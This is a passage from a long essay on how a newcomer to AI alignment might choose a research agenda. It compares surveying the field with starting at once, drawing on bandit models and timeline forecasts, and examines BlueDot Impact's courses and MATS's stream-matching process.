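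Mentor imprinting increases the survey's lead, because choosing well at the start matters more if she may not notice a mistake later. Suppose that, because of her first mentor's frame, she misses half of the failures, so that when her agenda is worthless, she stays on it to the end half the time. This halves both figures in the second row and leaves the others unchanged. Starting immediately then gives 3.60 + 2.43 = 6.03 months, and the survey gives 4.95 + 2.04 = 6.99, a lead of almost a month.

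Ruth loses about two months to imprinting whichever way she starts, far more than she could gain from the survey. She would also gain a lot by noticing failure sooner. If she started at once and recognized a bad agenda after 3 months instead of 6, she would have 30 months left for the second one. She could then expect 3.60 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 30 = 9.0 useful months, as many as with the survey. On these numbers, an honest review three months into the work, with someone outside her mentor's team, would help her as much as three months of reading beforehand.

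### What the model leaves out

The model counts every useful month as equal, but Ruth becomes a better researcher while she works under a mentor. If starting three months earlier made her 7 percent more productive over the rest of the period, the survey's advantage would disappear. Mentor-first advisers would probably expect a larger gain, at least for someone who has never run an experiment. Small projects during the survey would reduce that gain.

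She also can't start whenever she likes, and if a survey made her miss a MATS deadline, she could lose another 19 weeks. If she did nothing useful while she waited, her total after surveying would fall from 9.0 to about 7.6 months, less than if she had started at once. But if she did the reading in the evenings before leaving her job, or while waiting for an answer from a program, she would lose almost no research time.

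The model also treats agendas as either worthwhile or worthless, though some worthwhile ones may be much better than others. 80,000 Hours argues that some careers do 10 or 100 times as much good as others. If alignment agendas vary even a fraction as much, Ruth could gain a lot by choosing the better of two good ones. The model leaves out this gain, which biases it toward starting at once.

Someone working on one agenda can keep learning about others. The model allows for this only by giving Ruth a better second pick. In practice, she could attend another team's talks or read a critique of her own agenda each month, and leave for something better before her first agenda had clearly failed. The more her mentor encourages this, the less she needs to read before joining.

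### Slot machines and secretaries

Mathematicians study choices like Ruth's as bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to both explore, by trying different machines, and exploit, by playing the one that has paid best so far. The usual measure of success is regret, which is how much less the gambler wins than someone who played the best machine from the start.

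Mathematicians call a survey followed by a permanent commitment an explore-then-commit strategy. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore proved in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (2016) that, with two slot machines to choose between, such a strategy necessarily does worse than the best strategies that keep learning throughout. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) examines whether more stages of exploring can make up the loss. Ruth could schedule a second look at the field after six months of work, when she would understand the papers much better.

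Switching costs make the gambler's problem harder. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) shows that when payouts can change in any way, regret over T plays grows roughly as T^(2/3) if the gambler pays for each change of machine. Without that charge, it grows as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, regret over 1,000 plays is about 100 with the charge and about 32 without it. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) refines the first rate to (T/log T)^(2/3), which grows only slightly more slowly.

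However, Ruth will try two or three agendas in three years, far fewer than 1,000 plays, and she won't see what each one achieved. *What if you're working on the wrong cause?*, an essay on choosing between charitable causes, makes this objection to treating such choices as bandit problems. A gambler learns at once what a machine has paid, but a person who has spent a year on a cause may still not know how much good the year did. The essay's solution is to count each day of learning, by reading or by working, as one play. If Ruth has spent two weeks on interpretability and none on control, her next day of reading should probably go to control.

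The secretary problem is another model of when to stop searching. An employer interviews candidates one at a time and has to accept or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the top candidate, the employer should reject everyone in the first 37 percent of the search, then hire the next person who beats everyone so far. For Ruth, that would mean exploring for more than 13 of her 36 months. 80,000 Hours thinks this is too long because the model assumes exploring has no downside and counts only the very best choice as a success. The employer also can't go back to an earlier candidate, which makes the recommended exploration shorter, but probably not by enough to compensate.

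80,000 Hours considers it reasonable to spend 5 to 20 percent of a career, or 2 to 8 years, mainly on exploring. The essay on causes arrives at 2 to 8 person-years of research for someone who expects to work about 40 years. Both are rough judgments. Five to 20 percent of 36 months would be about 2 to 7 months, and the same share of 12 months would be about 3 to 10 weeks.

Ruth doesn't have to decide in advance how long her survey will last. *How much career exploration is enough?* suggests tracking whether new information still changes one's mind about which option is best, and stopping when it doesn't. She could rank her six agendas every Friday and stop once the order has stayed the same for two weeks. This only works if she also reads critics, since reading only supporters could keep her ranking stable for months.

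### Short forecasts

In bandit problems, the secretary problem and the simple model, exploring is more valuable when there is more time to use what one learns. Some forecasters now think alignment researchers have very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If Ruth's work stopped mattering at that point, she would have at most 12 months from January.

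In the model with switching, the result reverses if she has 12 months. Starting at once gives 0.10 × 12 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 3 = 1.74 useful months. A three-month survey that raises her chance to 15 percent leaves no time for a second agenda, so it gives 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. On the same assumptions, such a survey is better only if she has more than about 22 months.

But it would be rash for Ruth to plan on exactly 12, because the forecast has moved a lot within a year and could easily move again before she finishes her survey. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, the same three wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later, mainly because METR, a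 nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup from AI by November.

T could also extend past the date of a superhuman AI researcher, because human research could remain useful for a while, particularly for checking what the AI systems produce. A pause in development would also give everyone more time.

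If Ruth is uncertain, she should give the longer possibilities more weight than she might expect. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have 12 months or 60. With 60 months, starting at once gives 15.2 useful months and surveying first gives 16.7. Averaging these with the 12-month results gives 8.5 and 9.0, the same as if she knew she had 36 months. By surveying, she would lose about 0.4 useful months in the short case and gain 1.5 in the long one. She should still start at once if she thinks a month of work would do more than about four times as much good in the short case, perhaps because fewer people would have had time to help.

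80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd weighs the same considerations in a 2026 interview with the organization. Short timelines make each person's work more valuable because the world is less prepared, but young people have more to offer if they get time to build skills and reach influential positions. He suggests that young people plan for timelines somewhat longer than the shortest plausible ones, while established people can concentrate on the short ones.

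*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a post by a first-year university student, reaches a more extreme conclusion from invented numbers. It assumes that rushing into technical research yields 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while staying in school yields 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. With these numbers, the student would have to be about 91 percent sure of short timelines before rushing made sense. That threshold depends mostly on the 50, and would fall to about 62 percent if the figure were 10.

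Short timelines count most against long commitments. Rogers-Smith thinks a PhD looks like a poor choice if AGI is 5 years away, because the student probably won't do useful work in time, but less so if AGI is 15 years away. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* gives personal fit more weight than timelines, since many people shouldn't do a PhD no matter when AGI arrives.

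A short survey is still worth the time even under the 12-month forecast. If Ruth spends two weeks on it, she breaks even by raising her chance from 10 percent to only about 11.3, which means ruling out one or two bad agendas in ten. Todd wants people to move with urgency, but he still advises them to begin with a crash course on the main problems and proposed solutions, then talk to as many people in the field as they can before they apply.

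## Whether introductory courses form research judgment

Crash courses like the one Todd recommends already exist, and many newcomers take one before they have a mentor or an opinion of their own. A 30-hour course would take Ruth less than a fifth of a month. If she has 36 months available, the course is worth taking under the simple model if it raises her chance of choosing a worthwhile agenda from 10 percent to 10.05 percent. She could lose more than that time if the course teaches her one group's view of the field and she mistakes it for a neutral overview.

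### Thirty hours and a project

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course that runs for six days or six weeks. For each of its six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour Zoom discussion led by an AI safety expert. BlueDot says researchers will get a map of the field and work out which open problems they are best placed to tackle.

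The first unit explains why building AI safely is hard. The next four cover training safer models, testing for dangerous abilities, interpretability, and limiting the harm a misbehaving model could do. In the last unit, participants choose a focus and write a one-page plan. The outline beside BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* allows 2 hours 35 minutes for the interpretability lessons and 1 hour 50 minutes for choosing a focus.

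The lesson on choosing a focus is mostly about getting started. Its four core readings, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, cover becoming someone who gets things done, whether to do a project, how a software engineer can contribute within a week, and what safety teams need. Research agendas from funders, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research are optional. So are Wentworth's guide to independent research and Nanda's guide to interpretability, which appear in a lesson on making a plan. Ruth could therefore finish the unit without noticing that experienced researchers disagree about how to start.

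Graduates can then apply for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, where they spend 25 hours on a project, meet an expert and about eight peers for an hour each week, and publish a write-up. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability. The sprint is close to Nanda's stage of small projects, with the advantage that Ruth could ask an expert when she got stuck.

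Sprint participants get little time to compare agendas. BlueDot Impact sets ten minutes of core reading for choosing a project, and one of the three items is Arb's review, which has 800 links. Most people would sensibly pick a paper to extend. They would practice choosing a next experiment, but somebody else would already have decided that the question was worth asking.

### How agendas enter and leave a syllabus

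The course began as an introduction for a Cambridge reading group that newcomers kept leaving because they couldn't follow the discussion. Dewi Erwan and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student, put together a curriculum that became AGI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot took over running it.

Agent foundations had a small place in the early versions of the course. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes, lists governance as the default topic for week 7 and agent foundations as the alternative. In that year's archived syllabus, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* (2023) covers agent foundations. Two earlier units cover scalable oversight, which Ngo recommended at the time and now worries about. BlueDot Impact's unit list for a later version of the course no longer includes agent foundations.

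BlueDot Impact published a list of topics its eight-week course had left out. Besides agent foundations, it named shard theory, whose supporters think many context-dependent influences drive an AI's behavior, rather than one fixed goal. It also named developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's structure changes during training, and research on how multiple AI systems interact. BlueDot explained that the course had mostly covered experimental work on today's kinds of AI system, and that future systems may use different technology.

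Some of these topics have since entered the course. The core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* include one on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. The opening unit now includes a reading on risks from multiple AI systems. But agent foundations and shard theory are not among the main approaches BlueDot says the course covers, which are alignment training based on human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight.

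In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Adam Jones (2024), who worked on the course at BlueDot, reported that BlueDot was also considering dropping control. He wrote that it had come across as the less relevant topic in its week, that later sessions didn't build on it, that there were few good readings, and that people could pick it up fairly easily afterward. These are sensible reasons for a course designer, but none of them concerns whether control would work. A newcomer who treated the syllabus as a ranking of agendas would have been ranking them by how easy they are to teach.

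### Sorting the field

If BlueDot divided 30 hours equally among the roughly 70 agendas in Arb's review, each would get about 26 minutes. Any course this short has to leave most of them out and put the rest in an order that depends on a view of the problem.

In 2025, after more than 50 interviews with experts, BlueDot Impact planned a new set of courses around "defence in depth", the practice of using several safeguards because any one may fail. Its five layers are preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models can do, withstanding attacks, and adapting society to advanced AI. BlueDot places technical safety mainly in the detecting and constraining layers.

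Stacking safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five layers fails one time in five. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). If they share a cause, such as a system clever enough to get around all of them, they could all fail together one time in five. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be like that has little reason to spend a career improving one layer, and may think the course has skipped the main problem. One facilitator made a similar complaint in 2024, telling Jones that the techniques in the course didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

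Other teachers organize the field differently. MIT's student alignment group, MAIA, still uses the old name for its reading group. In its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), one week covers the gap between the goals people intend and the goals they specify, and another covers goals that a model may acquire in training without anyone specifying them. These weeks are organized around how misalignment arises, while BlueDot's current units are mostly organized around what people might do about it. A newcomer who took both courses would at least learn that the field has no agreed way to divide up its topics.

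BlueDot Impact does assign critics of interpretability. Its *Unit 4* lists four core readings for the lesson on how AI thinks, and one of them calls the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided. The optional readings include *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and an argument that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI. Ruth might not hear these arguments for a long time in an interpretability stream.

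But Ruth would probably skip the optional readings. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that few of them had more than 20 readers. He also found that discussions went better when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked only why it might not be enough. Even if the second question makes for worse discussions, Ruth has to answer it before committing to an agenda. When trial groups voted on statements about AI safety, Jones thought they agreed too much, and BlueDot looked for more controversial statements. The original statements may have been bland, or participants may have agreed because they had just read the same things.

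### Satisfaction, projects and taste

Participants in the March 2024 course gave the core readings an average of 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings, and 74 percent attended the last session before the project phase. In an end-of-course survey, 63 percent of responses praised the readings and exercises. Jones used this feedback to decide which readings to replace, and it is well suited to that. But like the ratings of AFFINE's seminar, it doesn't show whether anyone's view of the field became more accurate.

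He also counted how many participants finished a project.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects rated high quality | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

The share of participants who produced a good project almost doubled from one round to the next. In between, BlueDot stopped reshuffling groups before the project phase, published sample projects and grading criteria, and provided templates for proposals and write-ups, any of which could have helped. BlueDot also recruited judges more formally in June, after relying on its own staff, facilitators and contacts, so some of the increase may come from different graders.

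A template could also improve a project without improving its author's judgment. If a form asks Ruth how her project would reduce risk, she will write an answer, and the judges may prefer her project for it, but she may never ask herself that question again without a form to prompt her.

Jones did try to assess research taste, mainly from the submitted projects, and thought most people had gone from "poor" to "okay". He was more confident about participants' knowledge, because most of those he interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. This fits Nanda's view that taste takes longer to learn than concepts. But Jones called his impressions subjective, and he had not measured anyone's taste before the course.

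Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test of whether participants in an introductory course get better at assessing agendas. BlueDot's published figures cover whether people enjoyed the course, attended, finished a project or found a job, none of which measures whether graduates became better at choosing what to work on.

Participants' accounts suggest some progress. In a forum thread Clifford started about an earlier version of the course, one participant said it had become easier to tell when prominent people disagree, and another valued the chance to use terms wrongly and get corrected. Two wanted more arguments against the standard case for AI risk, and one of them said the course "didn't change my mind much". These are recollections from people who chose to comment, but noticing that experts disagree is a step toward forming an independent opinion.

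*Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is by a software engineer with a background much like Ruth's. The course gave the engineer "a working map" of areas they had never seriously studied, and the interpretability unit led them to start an interpretability project. They may well have chosen correctly. But in 2024 the interpretability session had the highest-rated readings of any session, so someone could choose that agenda for its merits or for its excellent introductions, and would probably feel equally convinced either way.

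### What graduates do next

BlueDot Impact reports on its homepage that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It doesn't say what counts as impactful or how it followed up with graduates. The figure is hard to reconcile with others. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, about as many as Erwan thinks work full time on making AI go well worldwide. The course page refers only to "100s" of alumni doing such work, although BlueDot reported in 2025 that about 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 trainees were in high-impact jobs. The definitions may differ, since BlueDot also teaches policy and biosecurity, and the 25 percent may cover only people who finished a recent course.

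Even an exact figure would partly reflect whom BlueDot Impact admits. BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants to its AGI Strategy course, which it strongly recommends taking before the technical one, and looks for people who are already applying for roles, building things or talking to researchers. Many of these people would have found work in the field anyway.

In 2022, the course organizers accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, 123 of them did. Most of the 105 newcomers had already wanted to enter the field when they applied, and the organizers estimated that only 20 would not have been working in it without the course. They thought the course had helped the other 85 enter the field sooner or do better work. There was no comparison group, so both estimates depend on what people wrote in their applications and remembered later.

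BlueDot also introduces promising participants to hiring managers and funds their projects. This could be very useful to Ruth, but it helps people find jobs in ways that have little to do with judgment. If BlueDot doubled the number of introductions and changed nothing else, its placement rate would probably rise, but its graduates would be no better at comparing agendas.

### One book in six weeks

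Lens Academy, another provider of AI safety courses, based its six-week introduction on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant who had expected a single book to feel restrictive came to prefer the format. Everyone had read the same argument, each discussion built on earlier chapters, and the participant felt they had formed a coherent model rather than collected isolated facts. They concluded that newcomers often need depth more than breadth.

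After reading a chapter, participants wrote down everything they could remember before looking back at it. They then noted what confused them, which claims they doubted and which assumptions they noticed. After that, they answered questions about the reading, and an AI tutor commented on their reasoning. Each participant had a partner who checked every week that they had done the work.

Ruth could learn a lot from this routine. If she can't reconstruct an argument from memory, she probably hasn't understood it well enough to reject it. But the participant credits the tutor, partner and recall exercises as well as the single book, and a broad course could use the first three. BlueDot has already combined depth with breadth in an exercise where each participant researches a topic and teaches it to someone else. Jones reported that this was among participants' favorites.

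The book also covers the danger in much more depth than the rival agendas. After six weeks, Ruth could explain in detail why two pessimistic researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but she would still know little about why someone might choose to work on control rather than interpretability. Lens Academy's founder, commenting on the participant's post, said the book "isn't perfect" and that the course would probably expand to cover the wider field and possible next steps. The academy's other courses already use dozens of separate readings.

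With one book, Ruth would at least know whose view she was learning. A syllabus drawn from dozens of authors looks more balanced, and she could easily forget that somebody chose them. But a coherent model can also be wrong, and recalling it accurately every week would reinforce the mistake. The participant already believed AI safety was important and reported changing their mind mainly about how people should learn it.

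### A test that would settle more

BlueDot could find out whether its course improves judgment by randomly choosing which accepted applicants start now and which wait six weeks. Both groups would take a flaw-finding test, like the one that could measure AFFINE's seminar, at the beginning and end of those six weeks. Random assignment should make the groups equally motivated, which the comparisons between 2024 rounds could not guarantee.

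The test should use proposals from agendas outside the syllabus, since otherwise people could pass it by remembering the readings. Examiners would plant a serious flaw in each. If 30 percent of the people who waited found the flaw and 45 percent of graduates did, BlueDot would need about 160 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This seems practical given how many people it teaches.

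Choosing an agenda well takes more than finding flaws. Nobody can grade the choice directly, because nobody knows which agendas will succeed, but participants could make predictions that researchers can check within a year or two. They might estimate the chance that a striking result will replicate, or that a team will abandon its current approach. A newcomer able to foresee that two leading interpretability teams would give up on full reverse-engineering would have had useful judgment for choosing a first project. If graduates predicted such outcomes no better than people still waiting to take the course, they would have little reason to rely on its overview of the field when choosing an agenda.

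A second experiment could measure how much the syllabus influences participants' choice of focus. BlueDot runs many small groups on the same material, so it could randomly assign half of them a lesson on agent foundations in place of one on interpretability. Suppose 25 percent of participants in those groups then chose agent foundations as their focus, compared with 5 percent in the others. A single lesson would have changed the choice of a fifth of the participants who received it, though some of them might have found a good fit they would otherwise have missed. A newcomer who knew this would have good reason to read about a few of the agendas the course leaves out before writing a one-page plan.

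BlueDot has already tried some of the necessary exercises. At BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, held in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026, 24 participants read primary sources, argued assigned positions, compared strategies and drafted memos about their career options. That is too few people for either experiment, but a future group could write one memo before arriving and another six months later. Ruth can make a similar comparison herself with any course. Before the first session, she would rank the agendas she has heard of and give a reason for each ranking. Afterward, she could check whether agendas moved up because of an argument she can repeat or because she had spent two and a half hours on them.

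## How fellowships match newcomers with a first mentor

Applicants to MATS also have to rank their options, and the ranking helps decide whom they will work for over the next three months and often the next year. MATS planned to place 120 fellows with 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest program so far. Many of those fellows probably came closest to choosing an agenda when they filled in the ranking form.

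### From application to extension

MATS divides its program into seven tracks, including Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance, and each track into streams. In the round for January 2027, according to MATS, applicants first chose one or more tracks. Those who advanced then applied to streams and ranked them. Applicants on the Empirical track had to pass tests of research taste and technical skill before applying to streams. In October and early November, mentors reviewed the applicants to their streams, often interviewed them, and ranked the ones they wanted. The final match used both sets of rankings.

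Ruth would therefore have chosen her tracks by 6 September and her streams later that month. One successful applicant to the previous round had about a week to apply to streams. The applicant spent 20 to 25 hours answering 14 questions for nine streams, and later recommended applying to only three to five. That is less than three hours per stream, much of it spent thinking through research proposals, so anyone who wants to compare agendas should do it beforehand.

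The next MATS round may better suit newcomers who want to survey the field first. Applications for June 2027 open on 17 December. In the previous summer round, the first stage closed on 18 January and further evaluations began late that month. If MATS keeps to that calendar, someone who starts reading when applications open will have more than a month before ranking any streams, enough to spend two weeks on each of two or three agendas.

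A MATS program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Since autumn 2026, MATS has run three a year, with start dates 16 to 19 weeks apart. If Ruth turned down a stream she didn't believe in, she would have to wait about four months for another chance and win a place again.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS reports that more than 80 percent of those who apply get one. About three quarters of all fellows continue, so a 12-week match usually turns into 9 to 15 months of work. MATS decides who continues partly on the mentor's endorsement and partly on a blind review of each fellow's research plan and poster, so a fellow who has begun to doubt the mentor's agenda has a reason to keep quiet about it.

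In 2024, when the extension lasted four months, MATS found that mentors were less involved and that fellows valued their greater autonomy. One fellow said it was easier to collaborate with people in other streams. But almost all had stayed on to continue research they had already begun, because ten weeks was too short to get strong results.

Sixteen fellows answered a survey near the end of that extension. At least 60 percent were uncertain about their career direction, including which research agendas are most promising. Six months of apprenticeship had evidently not settled this for them, though they might have been just as unsure after six months of reading.

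### Who chooses the project

MATS says that fellows develop their research directions with their mentors. Fellows have more say in some streams than in others, according to the descriptions MATS published for its summer and autumn 2026 programs.

| Stream | Who chooses the project | Scheduled meetings each week |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming in AI models | Mentors set the overall direction | 1 hour |
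| Benchmarks for cyber defense | Mentors assign the direction; fellows decide how to pursue it | 1 hour |
| AI control | The mentor proposes several projects; fellows can suggest others | 1 hour |
| ARC | Mentor and fellow decide together, within ARC's goals | At least 1 hour, often 2 to 3 |
| Abram Demski's agent foundations | Mentor and fellow settle on a topic by the second week | 1 hour alone, 2 in a group |
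| AI and biosecurity | The fellow chooses, if the mentor agrees | Two half-hours |

With an assigned project, Ruth doesn't have to come up with a good research idea, which is the skill that takes longest to learn. She can start experiments in the first week and practice skills that are quicker to learn. In the biosecurity stream, she could try several projects that week before picking one, but the mentor warns fellows not to expect help with debugging. Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly. A mentor like him can make up for a fellow's weak research taste, but a fellow who codes slowly will struggle.

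A fellow who can choose a project usually has much less freedom than one who can choose an agenda. Most ARC fellows work on several projects and some have several mentors, but everything they do has to serve ARC's research goals. Demski lets fellows influence the topic, but they choose it after discussing the current state of his research.

In a 12-week program of 40 hours a week, a fellow with a one-hour weekly meeting spends 12 of 480 hours with the mentor. The mentor also influences the other 468 hours by choosing or approving the fellow's work.

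### One application, many mentors

Some mentors pool their places in a shared stream, so one application covers all of them. The largest in summer 2026, which MATS called the "megastream", covered control, scalable oversight, model organisms, model internals, model welfare and security. Applicants could name preferred mentors but didn't have to choose one before arriving.

At the program's opening session, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows then had about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. They received their assignments in the second week, and the researcher who had pitched each project became its main mentor. By autumn the stream had become the "Anthropic Stream", with a similar week of pitches and trials.

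Spending a week trying out projects is a better way to choose than reading stream descriptions. Ruth could meet the mentors, look at the data and find out which projects already had working code. But she could test perhaps two or three projects in that week, whereas a biology student gets seven to ten weeks in each laboratory. She would also learn more about which project was ready to start than about which mattered most.

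Every project in the stream was also empirical research on language models. Ruth could compare control with scalable oversight there, but she would have had to apply to another stream to consider agent foundations. Because MATS counts the megastream as one stream, a fellow could get their first choice and still not know who their mentor would be.

### How often fellows got the stream they wanted

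The best data on these preferences are in MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, which covers the summer 2026 round. It is one of 31 unsigned analyses on a website separate from MATS's own, but MATS very probably produced them. The overview, MATS (2026), draws on five rounds of application data and mentors' evaluations of fellows, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. In MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, someone called Sanyu also points out a fault in an application form, and a staff profile, MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, identifies him as the person who runs the application process.

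An AI system seems to have done much of the work, since the pages mention saving caveats to "project memory". The written summaries also don't always match the data. According to one, alumni credit MATS with connections and a stronger résumé more than with skills, but skills come first in its own table. The counts are more trustworthy than the commentary, and the ones on matching add up.

| How the fellow had ranked the stream they joined | Fellows | Share |
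|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| No ranking submitted | 18 | 17% |

Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 61 percent joined one of their top three streams. The summary in *Part B* gives the figure as 73 percent, apparently because it leaves out the 18 who submitted no ranking. About one in four of the 90 who did submit one joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower.

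These figures probably make the matching look better than it was. MATS made 126 offers, and the people who declined may have been those with offers from streams they cared less about. Most applicants also had little choice of mentor, since only 189 of the roughly 1,060 people who got as far as applying to streams appeared on any mentor's list. Ruth can decide which streams to apply to, but after that the mentors' preferences will probably matter more than hers.

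On their first form, applicants could also name streams that interested them. Many later applied to streams they hadn't named, and MATS reports that a "meaningful fraction" got onto those mentors' lists, though that isn't the same as joining the stream. This suggests that first preferences were not very firm, but part of the effect comes from the form. On the tracks where naming streams was optional, 52 of 538 applicants named none, so every stream they later applied to counted as new.

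The analysis recommended making the early question even more optional, and MATS now asks applicants for their tracks first and their streams later. The change should help people who are still reading about the field when they apply.

None of these numbers measure how carefully anyone had compared the agendas. Ruth might rank interpretability first because she has weighed it against control, or because she recognizes the mentor's name. MATS could learn more by asking applicants to give the strongest objection to their first-choice agenda and to say what they would work on if that objection were right.

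### From one reading list to a hundred mentors

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. According to the organizers' account from the time, Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. For six weeks, at ten hours a week, participants worked through his reading list, and each explained and extended a piece of research he had selected. He then chose who would go on to a two-month program to work on problems from another of his lists. One participant later remembered the pilot as more open-ended than the apprenticeships that followed, but the organizers' account describes a narrower program.

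By summer 2022, applicants could choose among several mentors, including Hubinger and Wentworth, and SERI asked them questions specific to each mentor. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows and 7 mentors. So as MATS became more of an apprenticeship program, newcomers could choose from more agendas, though each still joined only one.

In 2023, the MATS organizers responded to worries that programs like theirs were filling the field with people who were naive or too deferential. They told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn their mentor's model of the problem without simply accepting its conclusions. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, so the organizers mixed the streams in housing and discussion groups. They also invited seminar speakers with opposing views. A month into the in-person program, each fellow had to write down the threat they were addressing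 and how their project would help. Several fellows switched mentors during the program when their interests diverged.

MATS later added research managers, who meet most fellows every week and help with plans, stalled projects and careers. Because mentors will be asked to endorse their fellows, a fellow may prefer to take some problems to a research manager instead. MATS also holds weekly lightning talks, where fellows present their interests to the rest of the cohort.

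*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, offers some evidence that this exposure has an effect. Fellows estimated how much they had improved on ten-point scales, averaging 1.9 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.5 for technical depth, 1.4 for research taste and 1.3 for constructing a theory of change. They believed they had gained most in breadth, even though they had spent the program on one mentor's agenda. These are only self-ratings, but they suggest that apprentices learn something about rival agendas.

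The other agendas a fellow hears about are the ones MATS has chosen to support. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to take about 80. The organizers wanted experts with a range of perspectives to guide their choice. According to Rocket and colleagues, the organizers had aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" in winter 2023–24 and had considered whether an agenda might lead to a new paradigm. Even so, 52 percent of the presentations that winter were on interpretability, and the organizers planned to reduce that share. An interpretability fellow who talked to other fellows at random would have heard about interpretability roughly half the time.

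### Programs that start somewhere else

Neel Nanda's stream makes people commit to an area sooner but tests the match for longer. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) set his deadline at 23 December, almost four weeks before the general one. His five-week online phase ended on 6 March, and the 12-week program began on 1 June. Anyone he accepted had tried interpretability and could have spent the 12 or so weeks in between comparing it with other agendas before committing to a summer of it. Probably few people use the time this way, since they have just won one of about eight places.

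The MATS Residency, a separate program, relies less on ranking by mentors. MATS staff review the applications, with input from advisers where appropriate. Staff and each accepted resident then draw up an individual plan, which according to MATS covers the research schedule, office arrangements, support and, in some cases, a peer who helps keep the resident on track. The residency probably suits someone who already has a research question better than it suits Ruth.

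A fellow in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where Ayonrinde improved the J-lens, may be able to choose a project, but the company has already decided which agendas to staff. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks for ideas in other disciplines, and Adam Shimi thought it had some chance of reaching the unusual recruits that Refine had missed. A biologist who joins such a program can compare a mentor's frame with one from biology, while Ruth has no comparable frame from another science.

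### Ranking streams

MATS compares applying to its streams with applying to PhD supervisors, and tells applicants to choose research that interests them. Interest alone is a poor guide for someone who has read about only two agendas. Applicants also have to consider how much time the mentor has, how much direction they need and where the stream could lead.

The evidence is clearest on mentors' time. In a survey of 72 alumni from its first four programs, MATS found that less helpful mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. Ruth can ask former fellows how often they actually met their mentor and how long they waited for comments on drafts. She should ask more than one, because a mentor who has taken on three more fellows since last year will have less time for each.

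The right amount of direction depends on what a newcomer can already do. Someone who programs well but has never chosen a research question would probably do best with a mentor who offers several projects and explains how they differ. Someone with a doctorate and their own research question would find that restrictive. MATS warns that people who want a structured curriculum or tightly defined tasks may not enjoy the program.

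Later prospects are harder to judge. According to the Anthropic stream's description, its fellows usually become first or joint first authors of a paper and often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. A mentor with many contacts can also give Ruth the endorsement that employers value most. But job markets change. Most fellows in the 2024 extension hoped to join a leading AI company, but about five months afterward MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and had done so. A stream's hiring record is also no evidence that its agenda is right, since companies hire for the agendas they already have.

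Ruth could use topic to decide which streams go on her list, and the other considerations to rank them. She would include a stream only if she could describe a plausible way for its work to make AI safer and would be willing to spend a year on it. If four streams qualify, a mentor who offers three hours a week should probably rank above one who has a slightly better topic but offers half an hour. Even if she got her fourth choice, she would be in a stream she was willing to spend a year on. She would gain little by adding streams she doubts, because MATS found in the summer 2026 data that applying to more streams made only a small difference after accounting for the strength of the application.

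After joining a mentor's stream, a newcomer should raise any serious doubts early. A request to change mentors in the second week disrupts everyone's work less than one in the tenth, when she also needs an endorsement for the extension.

### Where alumni go

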